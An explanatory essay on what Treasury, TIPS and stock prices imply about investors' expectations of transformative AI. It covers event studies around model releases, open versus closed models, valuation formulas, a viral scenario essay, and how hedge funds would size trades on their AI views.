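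Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates "surprisingly large" and the model's assumptions implausible. Adding up the estimates is also a problem, because the 30 releases came about five or six weeks apart and investors knew that more were coming. If a release is news, a day without one is also news, slightly in the other direction. Yields could drift up by ten basis points between releases and fall by ten around each one, with no lasting change in beliefs. Something like this ought to happen if investors are rational, because rational expectations shouldn't move in the same direction release after release. Thirty surprises in a row are possible, but traders would eventually learn to buy bonds before each release. The sum over 30 releases is therefore a poor estimate of how much beliefs changed, although it is still a good reason to distrust the simple model.

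### From disappointment to an open question

Andrews and Farboodi's interpretation of their results has changed a good deal in a year. *Pricing Transformative AI*, their July 2025 draft, estimated a change in bond yields of 0.132 points per release and suggested that recent models "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. By September, the paper had its present title and an estimate of 0.208 points. A Marginal Revolution post quoted the new abstract and answered the question in the paper's title with "No".

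That answer was already too simple. In September Andrews and Farboodi thought that investors did take the possibility seriously, since bonds that have nothing to do with AI had moved. They were unsure whether investors had been disappointed by the technology or impressed by it and worried about its consequences. Forecasters on Metaculus had become more optimistic about AI progress around the same releases, which pointed to the second. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews said he had expected growth expectations to rise, if anything. Farboodi suggested that investors might fear job losses and greater inequality, but said she had no specific evidence for that. (The article says that bond prices fell. Yields fell, so prices rose.)

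In the September version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi measured the size of yield changes around releases as well as their direction. They had expected large moves in both directions, but the size was not unusual, with p-values of 0.5 or more for Treasuries over the 15-day window. If a release gave investors important information, yields should have moved more than in other weeks. Instead they moved by the usual amount, but more often downwards. Each release may have had a small effect that was hidden within the bond market's normal movement, but the result makes it a more serious possibility that the downward pattern is a coincidence.

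The 2026 version covers more releases and corrects more strictly for multiple tests. Andrews and Farboodi still say that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously. But they no longer claim to know whether the fall in yields means that investors now expect lower growth, since other economic models predict lower yields even when investors become more optimistic about growth.

### Which explanations fit the other markets?

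Kung, Lustig and Paron think that growth from AI would make Treasury bonds safer. They report in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days around 17 earlier releases, and by 9.0 over fifteen days. Breakeven inflation and the term premium also fell, as their theory predicts. The three-day result is useful because a shorter window contains less unrelated news.

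If Treasuries had become safer, the price of credit default swaps on US debt, which insure against a government default, should have fallen too. Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual change in the price of five-year swaps, apart from some movement early in the window, even though five-year Treasury yields fell. The gap between company bond yields and Treasury yields should also have widened, since companies' finances do not improve when the government's do. It did not widen around the releases that brought general AI nearer.

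These results are evidence against the fiscal explanation, but they don't rule it out. The US government can always create dollars to pay its debts, so bondholders face more risk from inflation than from default, and default swaps don't cover inflation. But lower inflation can't explain why TIPS yields fell a lot around the 17 "nearer" releases. They also fell most at short maturities, whereas a better long-run budget should lower long-term yields most. Lower fiscal risk may explain part of the fall in ordinary Treasury yields, but probably not most of the fall in real yields.

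Maresca's explanation, based on frightened workers, and Caballero's, based on wealthy savers, are harder to test with bonds. In both, good news about AI makes shareholders richer, so share prices should rise when yields fall. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several leading laboratories, departed much from their usual path around either group of releases. In the 2025 sample, they had found modest increases in the S&P 500.

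The null result would count against both explanations if share prices were less volatile. If Nvidia's yearly volatility is about 50%, its return over a 60-day window has a standard deviation of nearly 25%. The average return over 17 releases would still have a standard deviation of about 6%, so a 5% gain with every good release would be hard to tell from noise. For the S&P 500, with a volatility of about 16%, the standard deviation of the average would be 2%. The null result therefore rules out only large gains for shareholders.

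The evidence is clearer against the view that AI news mainly makes companies want to borrow and build. More borrowing should have raised yields, but they fell. They fell on corporate bonds as well as Treasuries, so the cause was not specific to government debt. Cowen could still be right about what will happen when general AI arrives, since companies may not borrow on that scale until they can use it.

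### Open and closed models

The laboratories in the main sample keep their flagship models closed, so customers can use them only through a service the laboratory controls. Other developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download, modify and run the model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended an earlier version of the event study to 47 models released between November 2022 and August 2025, 23 of them open-weight and 24 closed.

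The 30-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points after the release of a closed model and rose by 11 to 15 after the release of an open one. Across all 47 models, the effect was close to zero.

This makes the total much less puzzling. Björkegren calculates that the 2025 estimates, added up, implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when those yields averaged about 4.25%. If open releases raised yields by a similar amount, investors' beliefs may have barely changed over the period. But it is puzzling that yields would respond differently to open and closed models, which use much the same technology. If yields fall because AI is advancing, they should fall after both.

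Björkegren offers several possible reasons for the difference. Open models let many more firms build their own AI systems, and those firms may need to borrow, while the largest technology companies can pay for much of their investment from profits. Investors may also think that open models will spread the gains more widely and raise growth more, or that they are more dangerous. All of these would push yields up. Inflation could also contribute to the difference, since expected inflation rose around open releases and fell around closed ones. The 30-year TIPS yield fell by only 7 to 10 basis points after closed releases and rose by 7 to 9 after open ones, so the gap between the two kinds of release is nearly half smaller in real yields than in nominal yields.

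Open models also tend to be less capable, and many come from China. Björkegren checked whether either fact explained the pattern. Neither a model's score nor its distance from the best model at the time made a consistent difference, and Chinese open models had much the same effect as other open models.

The rise in yields after open releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones. Björkegren measures both against the trend in yields on days that are not near any release, but more than four fifths of the trading days in the sample are within 15 days of a release, and about half of the rest are in the spring of 2023. The estimated trend for 30-year bonds is 0.3 basis points a day, which is not distinguishable from zero but adds up to about nine basis points over a 31-day window. If the true trend was zero, yields fell by less after closed releases and rose by more after open ones than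 estimated. If the trend was steeper than estimated, yields rose by less after open releases. The gap of 27 to 30 basis points between the two kinds of release is the same either way, and it is the most robust result in the paper.

Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around releases that brought the Metaculus forecast date nearer. In the central result of the July 2026 paper, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between those releases and ones that pushed the date back. Their samples may explain the disagreement. If open releases raise yields and closed releases lower them, mixing the two would hide any effect of forecasts. Among closed models alone, Björkegren's estimates do show a larger fall when the date moved nearer, but they are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, yields still fell around the releases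 that brought the date nearer, but the fall was less statistically significant.

Laboratories do not choose at random whether to publish a model's weights, and they may time open and closed releases differently. Björkegren accepts that this could produce the pattern even if bond markets did not react to AI. Many open releases also came soon after closed ones, so the same week of bond trading often counts toward both groups, and the regression can separate their effects only by assuming that they add up.

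## What do stock prices say about transformative AI?

Shares seem a more natural place than bonds to look for expectations about AI, because some companies could profit from it directly, but their prices may be hard to interpret. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, includes the five companies that spend most on AI data centres. In May 2026 it cost roughly 94 times its yearly dividends, according to Wachter and Wachter. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an appendix to their 2023 essay that reading AI timelines from share prices is "simply futile". Good news about AI can raise both profits and the rate at which investors discount them, and the profits may go to somebody else.

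### Dividends and discount rates

If a company's dividends grow at a steady rate forever, the sum of their discounted values has a simple form:

$$P=\frac{D}{R-g}$$

Here $D$ is next year's dividend, $R$ is the yearly return that investors require, and $g$ is the growth rate of dividends. If a share will pay $1 next year, investors require 6%, and dividends grow by 2% a year, the share is worth $25. If investors come to expect 3% growth and still require 6%, it is worth about $33. This is why people take a high price as a sign that investors expect fast growth.

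The required return will rise above 6% if the whole economy speeds up, because it is the safe interest rate plus a risk premium, and under the Ramsey rule the safe rate is $\rho+\sigma g$. With $\rho$ at 1%, a risk premium of 3%, and dividends that grow as fast as the economy, the formula becomes $P=D/(0.04+(\sigma-1)g)$.

| Growth of the economy and of dividends | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
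| 2% | $33 | $25 | $17 |
| 5% | $67 | $25 | $11 |
| 30% | no finite price | $25 | $3 |

When $\sigma=1$, growth raises dividends and lowers the value of each dollar to its owner in the same proportion, so the price doesn't move. Wachter and Wachter also use $\sigma=1$, and in their model a claim on all consumption costs 49.5 times annual consumption with or without an AI boom. When $\sigma=2$, the value of each dollar falls proportionally more than dividends rise, and a permanent boom would destroy most of the share's value. When $\sigma=0.5$ and growth is 30%, investors require a return of only 19%, so discounted dividends grow every year and their sum is infinite.

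Chow and colleagues make the same point, but their appendix reverses the condition. They write that growth lowers share prices when people readily shift spending between years ($\sigma$ below 1), but the table shows that growth raises prices in that case. They also cite the economist John Cochrane for the view that growth lowers share prices in practice. That requires $\sigma$ to be above 1, but they later estimated it at 0.53 from growth forecasts.

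Extinction risk lowers the price whatever $\sigma$ is. A yearly risk of 1% adds about one point to the required return, which cuts the $25 share to $20. Extinction risk and higher expected growth can also mask each other's effects on the price. With $\sigma=0.5$, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 3% would lift the share from $33 to $40, but if investors also began to expect a 1% yearly extinction risk, it would fall to $29. An observer who saw only the lower price might conclude that investors had lost interest in AI.

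### Whose profits?

The table assumes that dividends keep their share of the economy, but AI could easily raise or lower that share. A company that sells AI might take a much larger share, while the companies it replaces end up with nothing. An index that holds both could stay flat through the whole transition, which is one reason Andrews and Farboodi's null result for the S&P 500 around model releases is hard to interpret.

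Chow and colleagues give two more reasons why the listed companies might not gain. A government might nationalise a company that built transformative AI, or tax away the windfall. The company that builds it might also be unlisted, and they give the example of OpenAI, which was unlisted when they wrote.

One reader of the essay pointed out that Microsoft planned to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in exchange for a large share of OpenAI's revenue, so Microsoft shareholders would have an indirect stake. Microsoft's shares rose by about 1% when it announced the deal, which is within their normal daily movement. Another reader argued that chipmakers are mostly publicly listed and hard for newcomers to displace, and that investors should compare chipmakers' shares with other shares, not just look at their price. Nvidia's shares had risen by about 161% in less than a year.

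The comparison is an improvement because, if AI raises the discount rate for every company, dividing one share price by another removes most of the effect. But as a commenter on the same appendix noted, nobody can observe what Nvidia would be worth without AI, so we can't tell how much of its value at the time, about $400 billion, came from hopes of a boom. Studies of how prices change when news arrives avoid this problem, as they do for bonds.

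### Firms whose work AI can do

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) studied the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It looked at companies whose employees do work that AI might speed up, not at companies that sell AI.

"Generative AI and Firm Values" used an OpenAI model to judge whether tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each of 19,265 tasks takes without loss of quality. The tasks came from an official American database of occupations. The paper then used millions of online employee profiles to work out how many people each company employs in each occupation, and so how exposed the company is. Among the largest firms, IBM was the most exposed. The paper sorted companies into five groups by exposure and calculated the return on buying the most exposed group and shorting the least exposed, a portfolio it named "Artificial Minus Human".

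The portfolio gained about 5% in the two weeks after the release, according to the revised paper's abstract. Mirova's *Generative AI and Firm Values*, an asset manager's summary of the revision, puts the gain at 0.45% a day, or 0.35% after adjusting for five characteristics, such as company size, that usually explain differences in returns. The sample has 2,518 firms. Schubert told a conference that the portfolio rose again when OpenAI released GPT-4. He also said that firms with more of their own data, or more employees able to use it, gained most (transcript in Atlanta Fed, *The Economic Value of Generative AI*, 2026).

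ChatGPT came out on the day that Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, signalled slower interest-rate rises, and the S&P 500 jumped by 3%. The more exposed firms tend to have few physical assets and high valuations, which makes them sensitive to interest rates, so Powell's signal may explain some of their gains. It probably doesn't explain most of them. The adjustment for five characteristics removes some of the interest-rate effect, the result also holds among firms in the same industry, and there was a second rise when GPT-4 was released.

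Even taken at face value, 5% is small. A company with revenue of $100, a wage bill of $30 and a profit of $10 would be worth 5% more if its profit rose permanently by 50 cents, which is less than 2% of its wage bill. If ChatGPT halved the time needed for 30% of its work, the company could save 15% of its wage bill. So investors seem to have expected firms to adopt the technology slowly, or to have to pass most of the savings on to customers. Schubert's own rough estimate is that 2023 models could provide about $1 trillion of labour value a year, between 3% and 4% of American GDP at the time. An economy growing at 30% a year would add that much in about six weeks.

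Not every exposed firm gained. In the 2023 version of the paper, finance and transport companies lost value overall after the release, and among property companies the more exposed ones did worse. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest that new competitors may displace some of these firms.

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured companies' exposure to AI from data on how much people use it. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models, and cover 380 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) between January 2024 and April 2026. They combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one index, and estimated how closely each company's share price moved with it.

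The fifth of stocks that moved most closely with AI use later outperformed the bottom fifth by 0.60% a week. Around frontier model releases, the gap was 1.7% over five trading days, or 0.9% after adjusting for the usual characteristics (significant only at the 10% level). Excluding release weeks reduced the weekly gap to 0.34%.

A gain of 0.60% a week compounds to 37% a year, which seems too much to be compensation for risk alone. More likely, AI kept turning out better for these companies than investors had expected, and Borri and colleagues accept that changing expectations could account for the result. But the study covers only 28 months, when AI use was growing extremely fast, and OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, with software developers overrepresented among its users. The results show that investors kept revising their views on which companies AI helps, but not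 whether they ever expected the economy as a whole to change much.

### AI shares as insurance

Investors might pay a high price for AI shares without being optimistic. Someone who fears that AI will take their income may want to own shares in the companies that would profit if it did. Chen (2026) models this motive in *Hedging the Singularity*.

Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied a 1.5-page outline and a set of tests for the paper. AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote the model, proofs, code and text, revising them until most of the tests passed. Chen chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand. He wrote the preface himself, and it lists mistakes that remain. One proposition is wrong as stated because of an error in his outline, but it concerns whether people would want to block AI, not how they price shares. Solving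 the pricing formula again gives the published figures for the case described below.

In the model, each year brings a small chance of a "singularity" that raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household 25% poorer. Dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level at AI companies and 1.2 times at other companies. The household is quite risk-averse ($\sigma=4$), so a dollar is worth about three times as much to it after the singularity as before. AI shares therefore pay most when the household values money most. If the annual chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times, a ratio of 2.0. If one singularity in five causes extinction, the ratio falls to 1.7, because dividends are worth nothing to the household after extinction.

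In the model, most of the extra price of AI shares comes from their value as insurance against a singularity that lowers the household's consumption, and the rest comes from faster dividend growth. If the same singularity left consumption unchanged, AI shares would trade at about 1.2 times the multiple of other shares. Investors could therefore value AI shares at twice the multiple of other shares while putting the chance of a singularity at only 1% a year.

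The paper's mechanism is more convincing than its assumptions. With $\sigma=4$, ordinary growth of 2% adds eight percentage points to interest rates, and the safe real rate is about 10% under the paper's own pricing rule, more than three times the actual yield on TIPS. The paper's valuations are also far too low, with AI shares at 26.5 times dividends when the S&P 500 as a whole trades at 94 times. The ratio between the two kinds of share might hold under a better calibration, but the numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

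A deeper problem is that the model fixes the household's loss at 25%, whatever shares it owns. But people who bought enough AI shares would lose less and so want less insurance. Chen answers that they can't buy enough, because founders and early investors hold much of the equity and some future winners do not exist yet. This is plausible for a worker with modest savings, but less so for the wealthy investors who own most shares, because their income depends less on wages and they can often buy into private companies.

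The evidence on returns doesn't support the insurance theory either. People accept a low average return on insurance, so AI shares should on average earn less than others until the singularity comes, but Borri and colleagues found that shares in the companies most exposed to AI use earned much more. Growing demand for insurance could have raised prices during the months studied, and companies whose shares move with AI use are not quite the same as AI companies (retailers were the most positively exposed industry). Still, the data so far don't favour the insurance theory over simple optimism about profits.

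### A fictional crisis

The fear in Chen's model was briefly in the news in February 2026. On Sunday the 22nd, Citrini Research, which publishes a popular financial newsletter, released "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written with Alap Shah in the form of a memo from June 2028. Its opening lines, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, describe it as "a scenario, not a prediction".

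In the scenario, AI succeeds. Companies replace office workers, the workers stop spending, and the gains go to the owners of computing power, such as Nvidia. According to Turakhiya (2026), *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash*, the S&P 500 falls to 3,500, about half its actual level at the time. The scenario is the clearest popular statement of the idea, which the formulas above also allow, that the share index could fall because AI works.

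On the Monday the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by more than 800 points, or less than 2%, and only 27% of shares rose. DePorre (2026), a columnist for TheStreet Pro, named the essay as the main reason. Another TheStreet Pro columnist noted that the financial media had spent most of the day blaming President Trump's attempts to preserve his tariffs, but thought that fear of AI had done more of the damage. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that the fall may have been "partly caused" by a work of fiction. People were already nervous that month. Fortune (2026) reports that an earlier warning to office workers, by the AI executive Matt Shumer, had 85 million views.

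Nobody can tell how much of one day's fall came from tariffs and how much from an essay, but the size of the fall limits the effect the essay could have had. If investors add one percentage point to the probability they give to the index halving, the index should drop by about 0.5%. If the essay alone had caused a 1.5% fall, investors would have raised that probability by about three points over a weekend. That is a noticeable change, but they would still think such a crash unlikely.

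If the essay did move prices, that would count against the efficient market hypothesis, because the essay offered an argument but no new facts, and prices should already reflect any argument that investors could have worked out for themselves. Within four days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had published a rebuttal accusing Citrini of ignoring basic macroeconomics, as *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes. A trader who believed the rebuttal could have bought the shares that had fallen.

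### What growth do current prices need?

Wachter and Wachter avoid some of these problems by starting with what companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and were forecasting about $755 billion for 2026. That forecast is about 2.4% of American GDP, compared with 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter, one of whom works at the hedge fund Point72, estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

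Their method asks how much more productive AI capital must have become for this spending to pay. They assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced equipment that was wearing out at 25% a year, which implies a stock of $620 billion. If productivity rises by a factor $k$, the best size for the stock also rises by $k$. Spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027, $2,452 billion in all, then has to replace the old equipment for one year, enlarge the stock, and replace the larger stock for three years:

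$$2452=620\,\bigl(0.25+(k-1)+3\times0.25\,k\bigr)$$

The answer is $k\approx2.7$. If AI is less productive than that, the companies are losing money on the investment.

A 2.7-fold gain in a sector that began with about 3% of the economy would raise GDP by about 5% in total by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also consider one or two further gains of the same size, which would raise GDP by 20% or 58%. They call the case with two further gains the singularity, but even that amounts to growth of about 8% a year. By comparison, growth of 30% a year would make GDP more than six times as large after seven years. They assume a 50% chance of one further gain and a 25% chance of two to express maximum uncertainty, so the spending data support only the first gain.

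The spending reflects managers' beliefs, which can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter raise the possibility of a bubble. They also point out that companies racing for the same market may each invest as though they will win it, in which case total spending overstates how productive AI is. High share prices could be part of the same process. In Caballero's model, temporary optimism makes prices too high for the profits that follow, even when the economy reaches its richer state.

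Wachter and Wachter use the dividend formula to infer expected long-run growth from share prices. A price of 94 times dividends is a dividend yield of 1.06%. They add a risk premium of 5% to a 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7% and round the required return up to 8%. Subtracting the dividend yield, they conclude that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year after inflation.

That result is fragile. Large American companies have recently spent more on share buybacks than on dividends. If buybacks and dividends together equal 2.5% of the index's value, the required growth falls to about 5%. If investors also demand a risk premium of only 3%, required growth falls to about 3%, no faster than the American economy's average growth in the second half of the twentieth century. If the economy grew at 7% forever, a safe real rate of 2.7% would be far too low under the plain Ramsey rule unless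 $\sigma$ were about 0.24. In Wachter and Wachter's model, uncertainty about growth keeps the rate low.

Individual AI companies need much faster growth than the index does to justify their share prices, but this too can happen in an ordinary economy. Suppose a company is worth $4 trillion and pays its shareholders $40 billion a year, and they require an annual return of 8%. The payments provide only 1%, so the company's value has to grow by 7% a year, reaching $7.9 trillion after ten years. If growth then slows to 3%, the company must pay out 5% of its value, or about $390 billion a year. Its payments must therefore grow by 26% a year for a decade.

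American GDP is about $31.5 trillion. If it grows by 2% a year, it will be about $38 trillion in ten years, and the company's payments will be 1% of it. Five such companies would need 5% of GDP, which is nearly half the share that all American companies now earn after tax. That would be an extraordinary concentration of profit, though less so if much of the money came from customers abroad, but it would not require the economy to grow faster than usual. A company could earn enough from advertising, office software and cloud computing to justify its price without transformative AI.

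Now suppose that the economy does grow by 30% a year for those ten years and the company still ends up with 1% of it. It would pay out $4.3 trillion in the tenth year, more than its market value today. But with $\rho=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$, investors who expected to be nearly 14 times richer by then would value that payment at $285 billion now. They would put the same value on a tenth-year payment of 1% of GDP in the ordinary economy.

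## How would hedge funds push prices towards value?

The models so far mostly treat investors as one group with one opinion about AI. In practice investors disagree, and a hedge fund that thinks the others are wrong can trade on its own estimate. Its trades move the price, but usually by much less than the fund thinks it should move, because the fund limits how much money it will risk on its estimate.

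### Sizing one trade

Suppose a 30-year inflation-linked bond pays a 2.5% coupon and costs $100, so its real yield is also 2.5%. A hedge fund with $1 billion of capital expects transformative AI to push short-term real interest rates up to an average of 5.5% over the bond's life. Discounted at 5.5%, the bond's payments are worth $56. The fund should therefore short the bond, but it has to decide how much to sell.

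It does not expect to collect the whole $44 soon. Suppose it thinks the yield will rise by 0.3 points over the next year, a tenth of the way to 5.5%. The bond's duration is about 21, so the price would fall by about 6%. Plenty of other news moves the price too, and the fund puts the standard deviation of the bond's yearly return at 20%. (For simplicity, the interest on the cash from the sale covers everything the fund owes to the bond's lender.)

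Doubling the position doubles the expected gain. It also doubles the possible losses, and a loss twice as large usually does a fund more than twice as much harm. In 1980 Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, built a model of trading on the standard rule for a trader who dislikes risk in this way:

$$X=\frac{\text{expected gain per dollar}}{a\times\text{variance}}$$

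Here $X$ is the size of the position in dollars and $a$ is the trader's risk aversion. They gave every trader the same $a$, however rich. Losing $1 million matters less to a large fund than to a small one, so it is more realistic to set $a$ to some number, say 3, divided by the fund's capital. The variance is the square of 20%, or 0.04. The fund should short bonds worth $0.06/(3\times0.04)=0.5$ of its capital, or $500 million.

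| Short position | Expected gain over the year | Cost of the risk | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $15 million | $4 million | $11 million |
| $500 million | $30 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| $750 million | $45 million | $34 million | $11 million |
| $1 billion | $60 million | $60 million | 0 |

The cost of the risk is the sum the fund would pay to get rid of it. At $1 billion, the risk cancels the whole expected gain, even though the fund still believes the bond is worth little more than half its price.

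If the yield rises to 4%, half the gap has closed. The expected gain for the following year is then about 3%, and the rule gives a position about half as large, so the fund buys some bonds back. At 5.5% it would have no position. A fund that follows the rule never pushes the price all the way to its estimate of value, because it needs some remaining gap to justify the risk.

### Whose beliefs set the price?

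Somebody has to buy what the fund sells, and the buyers can use the same rule. Let $V_i$ be the value that investor $i$ puts on the bond, $P$ the price, $v$ the variance of the bond's value, and $T_i=1/a_i$ the investor's capacity for bearing risk. The investor wants to own $T_i(V_i-P)/v$ bonds, and a negative number means a short position. The price has to settle where all these holdings add up to $S$, the number of bonds that exist. Solving for $P$ gives

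$$P=\sum_i w_iV_i-\frac{vS}{\sum_j T_j},\qquad w_i=\frac{T_i}{\sum_j T_j}$$

The first part is the average of everyone's estimates, weighted by their capacity to bear risk. The second part is a discount that compensates investors for the risk of holding the bonds, which appears in the yield as a term premium.

Suppose hedge funds that expect transformative AI have 5% of the total capacity and think the 30-year real rate should be 5.5%. Everyone else, with 95%, thinks it should be 2.5%, premium included. The market rate is then about

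$$0.95\times2.5\%+0.05\times5.5\%=2.65\%$$

The formula strictly requires averaging the two prices, not the two rates. This gives 2.60%, which differs from the average of the rates because the relationship between price and yield is curved. With either method, the funds move the market rate by less than a sixth of a percentage point, although they disagree with it by three percentage points.

A fund's capacity to move prices depends on its risk tolerance and confidence as well as its wealth, although Chow and colleagues describe prices, crudely as they admit, as a wealth-weighted average. When Grossman and Stiglitz allow traders to differ in what they know, each group's weight is divided by the variance it sees in the asset. If the AI funds thought the bond had half the variance that everyone else saw, their 5% would count as 9.5% and the market rate would be 2.8%. The funds would have the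 same weight even if their confidence were unjustified.

### How the funds' weight can grow

Profits increase a fund's capital and therefore its weight, but slowly. The fund in the example expects to earn $30 million a year on $1 billion, or 3%. If the AI funds' capital grew 3% a year faster than everyone else's, their share of capacity would rise from 5% to 6.6% in ten years, which would add only 0.05 percentage points to the market rate.

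New clients can do it much faster. If a couple of good years persuaded pension funds and endowments to hand over enough money to double the AI funds' capital every year for three years, the funds would have 30% of the capacity and the market rate would be 3.4%. (Clients can also leave after a bad year, and the process then runs backwards.)

Hedge funds can move the price by persuading other investors, even if no money changes managers. If investors with another 10% of the capacity came to agree with the funds, the market rate would rise from 2.65% to 2.95% at once. These investors wouldn't have to short anything, because a pension fund that sells $10 billion of long bonds has the same effect on the price as a hedge fund that borrows and sells $10 billion of them. A fund that has already taken its position therefore has a good reason to publish its argument, especially if it could convince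 people who manage more money than it does.

### How much selling moves yields?

An effect of 0.15 points would be hard to notice. The yield on ordinary 30-year Treasuries rose by 0.26 points in the week to 13 November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Weekly Spread* (2026). But the example may understate the effect of the funds' selling, because it assumes that everyone else will buy more bonds whenever the yield rises a little.

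Suppose 0.75 points of the 2.5% yield is payment for risk. When the yield rises to 2.65%, the other investors get 0.90 points for the same risk, a fifth more than before, so under the rule they hold a fifth more bonds. Their holdings go from 95% of the market to 114%. The AI funds have sold them the 5% they used to own and another 14% that they borrowed. So in this model, the AI funds have to sell bonds equal to 19% of the market to raise the yield by 0.15 points. Richter puts the marketable debt of the US Treasury at $31.8 trillion, and 19% of that is about $6 trillion.

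The Federal Reserve did the reverse in the early 2010s, when it bought long-term bonds to lower long-term yields. John Williams, then president of the San Francisco Fed, summarized studies of these purchases as showing that every $600 billion lowered the ten-year yield by 0.15 to 0.25 percentage points. The American economy is now about twice as large in dollars, so the equivalent today is roughly $1.2 trillion. At that rate, $6 trillion of selling would raise yields by 0.75 to 1.25 points, five to eight times as much as in the example. The comparison is rough, and the Fed's purchases may have worked partly by convincing traders that short-term rates would stay low. Still, real bond buyers seem to respond to price a good deal less than the model assumes.

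TIPS are a much smaller market, with $2.16 trillion outstanding, and the Fed still owned $380 billion of them in July 2026. The AI funds in the example would have to sell slightly more than the Fed owned to move the TIPS yield by 0.15 points. Richter's account of the negative real yields of 2021 does not separate the effect of the Fed's buying from the effect of its near-zero short-term rate.

Economists have argued about the same question for shares. In most models of the stock market, flows of money hardly affect prices. If a state investment fund bought 10% of the American stock market, for example, prices in those models would rise by less than 1% (Koijen, 2022, *Macro Finance in Inelastic Markets*). But *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the total value of shares by about $5, with a range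 of $3 to $8. The estimate is based on unusual trades by individual large institutions, after removing what the institutions did in common, because such trades are less likely to be a response to economic news.

Their explanation is that many investment funds follow fixed rules. Suppose funds that must keep 80% of their money in shares own the entire stock market, worth $80, along with $20 of bonds. A saver now gives them another $1 of bonds. The funds try to swap 80 cents of it for shares, but nobody else has any to sell, so the price goes up until the rule is satisfied again. With $21 of bonds, the shares have to be worth $84. The funds tried to buy 80 cents' worth of shares and raised the value of the stock market by $4, five times as much.

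The multiplier for government bonds must be far smaller. If it were five, selling 1% of the Treasury market, about $320 billion, would cut prices by 5%, which at an average duration of about four years means yields would rise by 1.25 percentage points. The Fed's experience suggests a rise of about 0.05 points. A likely reason is that an investor who finds ten-year Treasuries expensive can buy seven-year ones, while the whole stock market has no such close substitute. Bouchaud (2021) argues in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* that flows move prices in every kind of asset, but in his theory the multiplier rises with an asset's volatility and falls with the share of it that trades each day. Most Treasuries are less volatile than shares and trade in enormous volume, so his theory also implies a smaller multiplier for them.

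Bond investors who follow fixed rules would still increase the AI funds' influence. If only a fifth of the other investors adjusted their holdings when yields changed, the funds would have 5/24 of the capacity that responds to yields, and the market rate in the example would be 3.1% instead of 2.65%. Mistaken investors would gain influence in the same way, so a wave of nervous savers buying bonds would push yields away from value just as effectively.

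The evidence is mixed on whether trading has a lasting effect on prices. Gabaix and Koijen's data fit a long-lasting effect. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) cites work by Joshua Coval and Erik Stafford showing that when client withdrawals forced mutual funds to sell shares, the prices later recovered. A fund that shorts bonds must eventually buy them back, and if nobody else has changed their mind by then, the yield should return to where it started.

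Large trades can therefore have little effect on Treasury yields. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin contrasts bond yields with people in San Francisco who are moving tens of billions of dollars because they expect another industrial revolution soon. The Fed's experience implies that if they had shorted $50 billion of ten-year Treasuries instead of building companies, the yield would have risen by about one basis point.

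### What a fund could trade

The most direct trade is to short long-term inflation-linked bonds. In 2023 Chow and colleagues suggested shorting LTPZ, an exchange-traded fund that holds long-dated TIPS and had a duration of 20 years. They calculated that a three-percentage-point rise in real yields would make its shares fall by 60%, but the fall would be nearer 45% because the relationship between price and yield is curved.

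Ordinary Treasuries are easier to short than inflation-protected ones, but the trade then also depends on inflation. If AI cuts production costs and investors come to expect lower inflation, ordinary yields can fall while real yields rise, and the short seller loses money despite being right about real rates. The main Treasury futures (contracts to buy or sell a bond at an agreed price on a later date) have the same drawback, but the seller puts up only a few percent of the bond's value as a deposit. A person or charity without a trading account can get much the same exposure by taking out a long-term fixed-rate loan.

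Exchange-traded funds can also do the shorting. One, TTT, aims for three times the opposite of the daily return on Treasuries of 20 years or more. Chow and colleagues estimate that a three-point rise in yields would produce a cumulative gain of 162%, which is three points times a duration of 18 times the fund's leverage of three. But the fund resets its leverage every day, so its return also depends on the path bond prices take. If bonds fall by 10% one day and regain it all the next, the fund gains 30% and then loses 33%, which leaves its owner 13% poorer although bond prices haven't changed. Over several years of ups and downs, the loss can be large.

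A fund that worries about the Fed more than about AI can bet on the gap between long and short yields. It shorts $100 of a long bond with a duration of 20 and buys $400 of a five-year bond with a duration of 5. If all yields rise by one point, it gains about $20 on the long bond and loses about $20 on the five-year bond. If long yields rise more than short ones, it makes money. In the earlier bond formula, with a 1.65% rate without AI, doubling the yearly arrival probability from 1.7% to 3.4% raises the five-year real yield by 0.8 points and the 30-year yield by 1.5. The fund then gains roughly $15, compared with about $30 from the short position alone.

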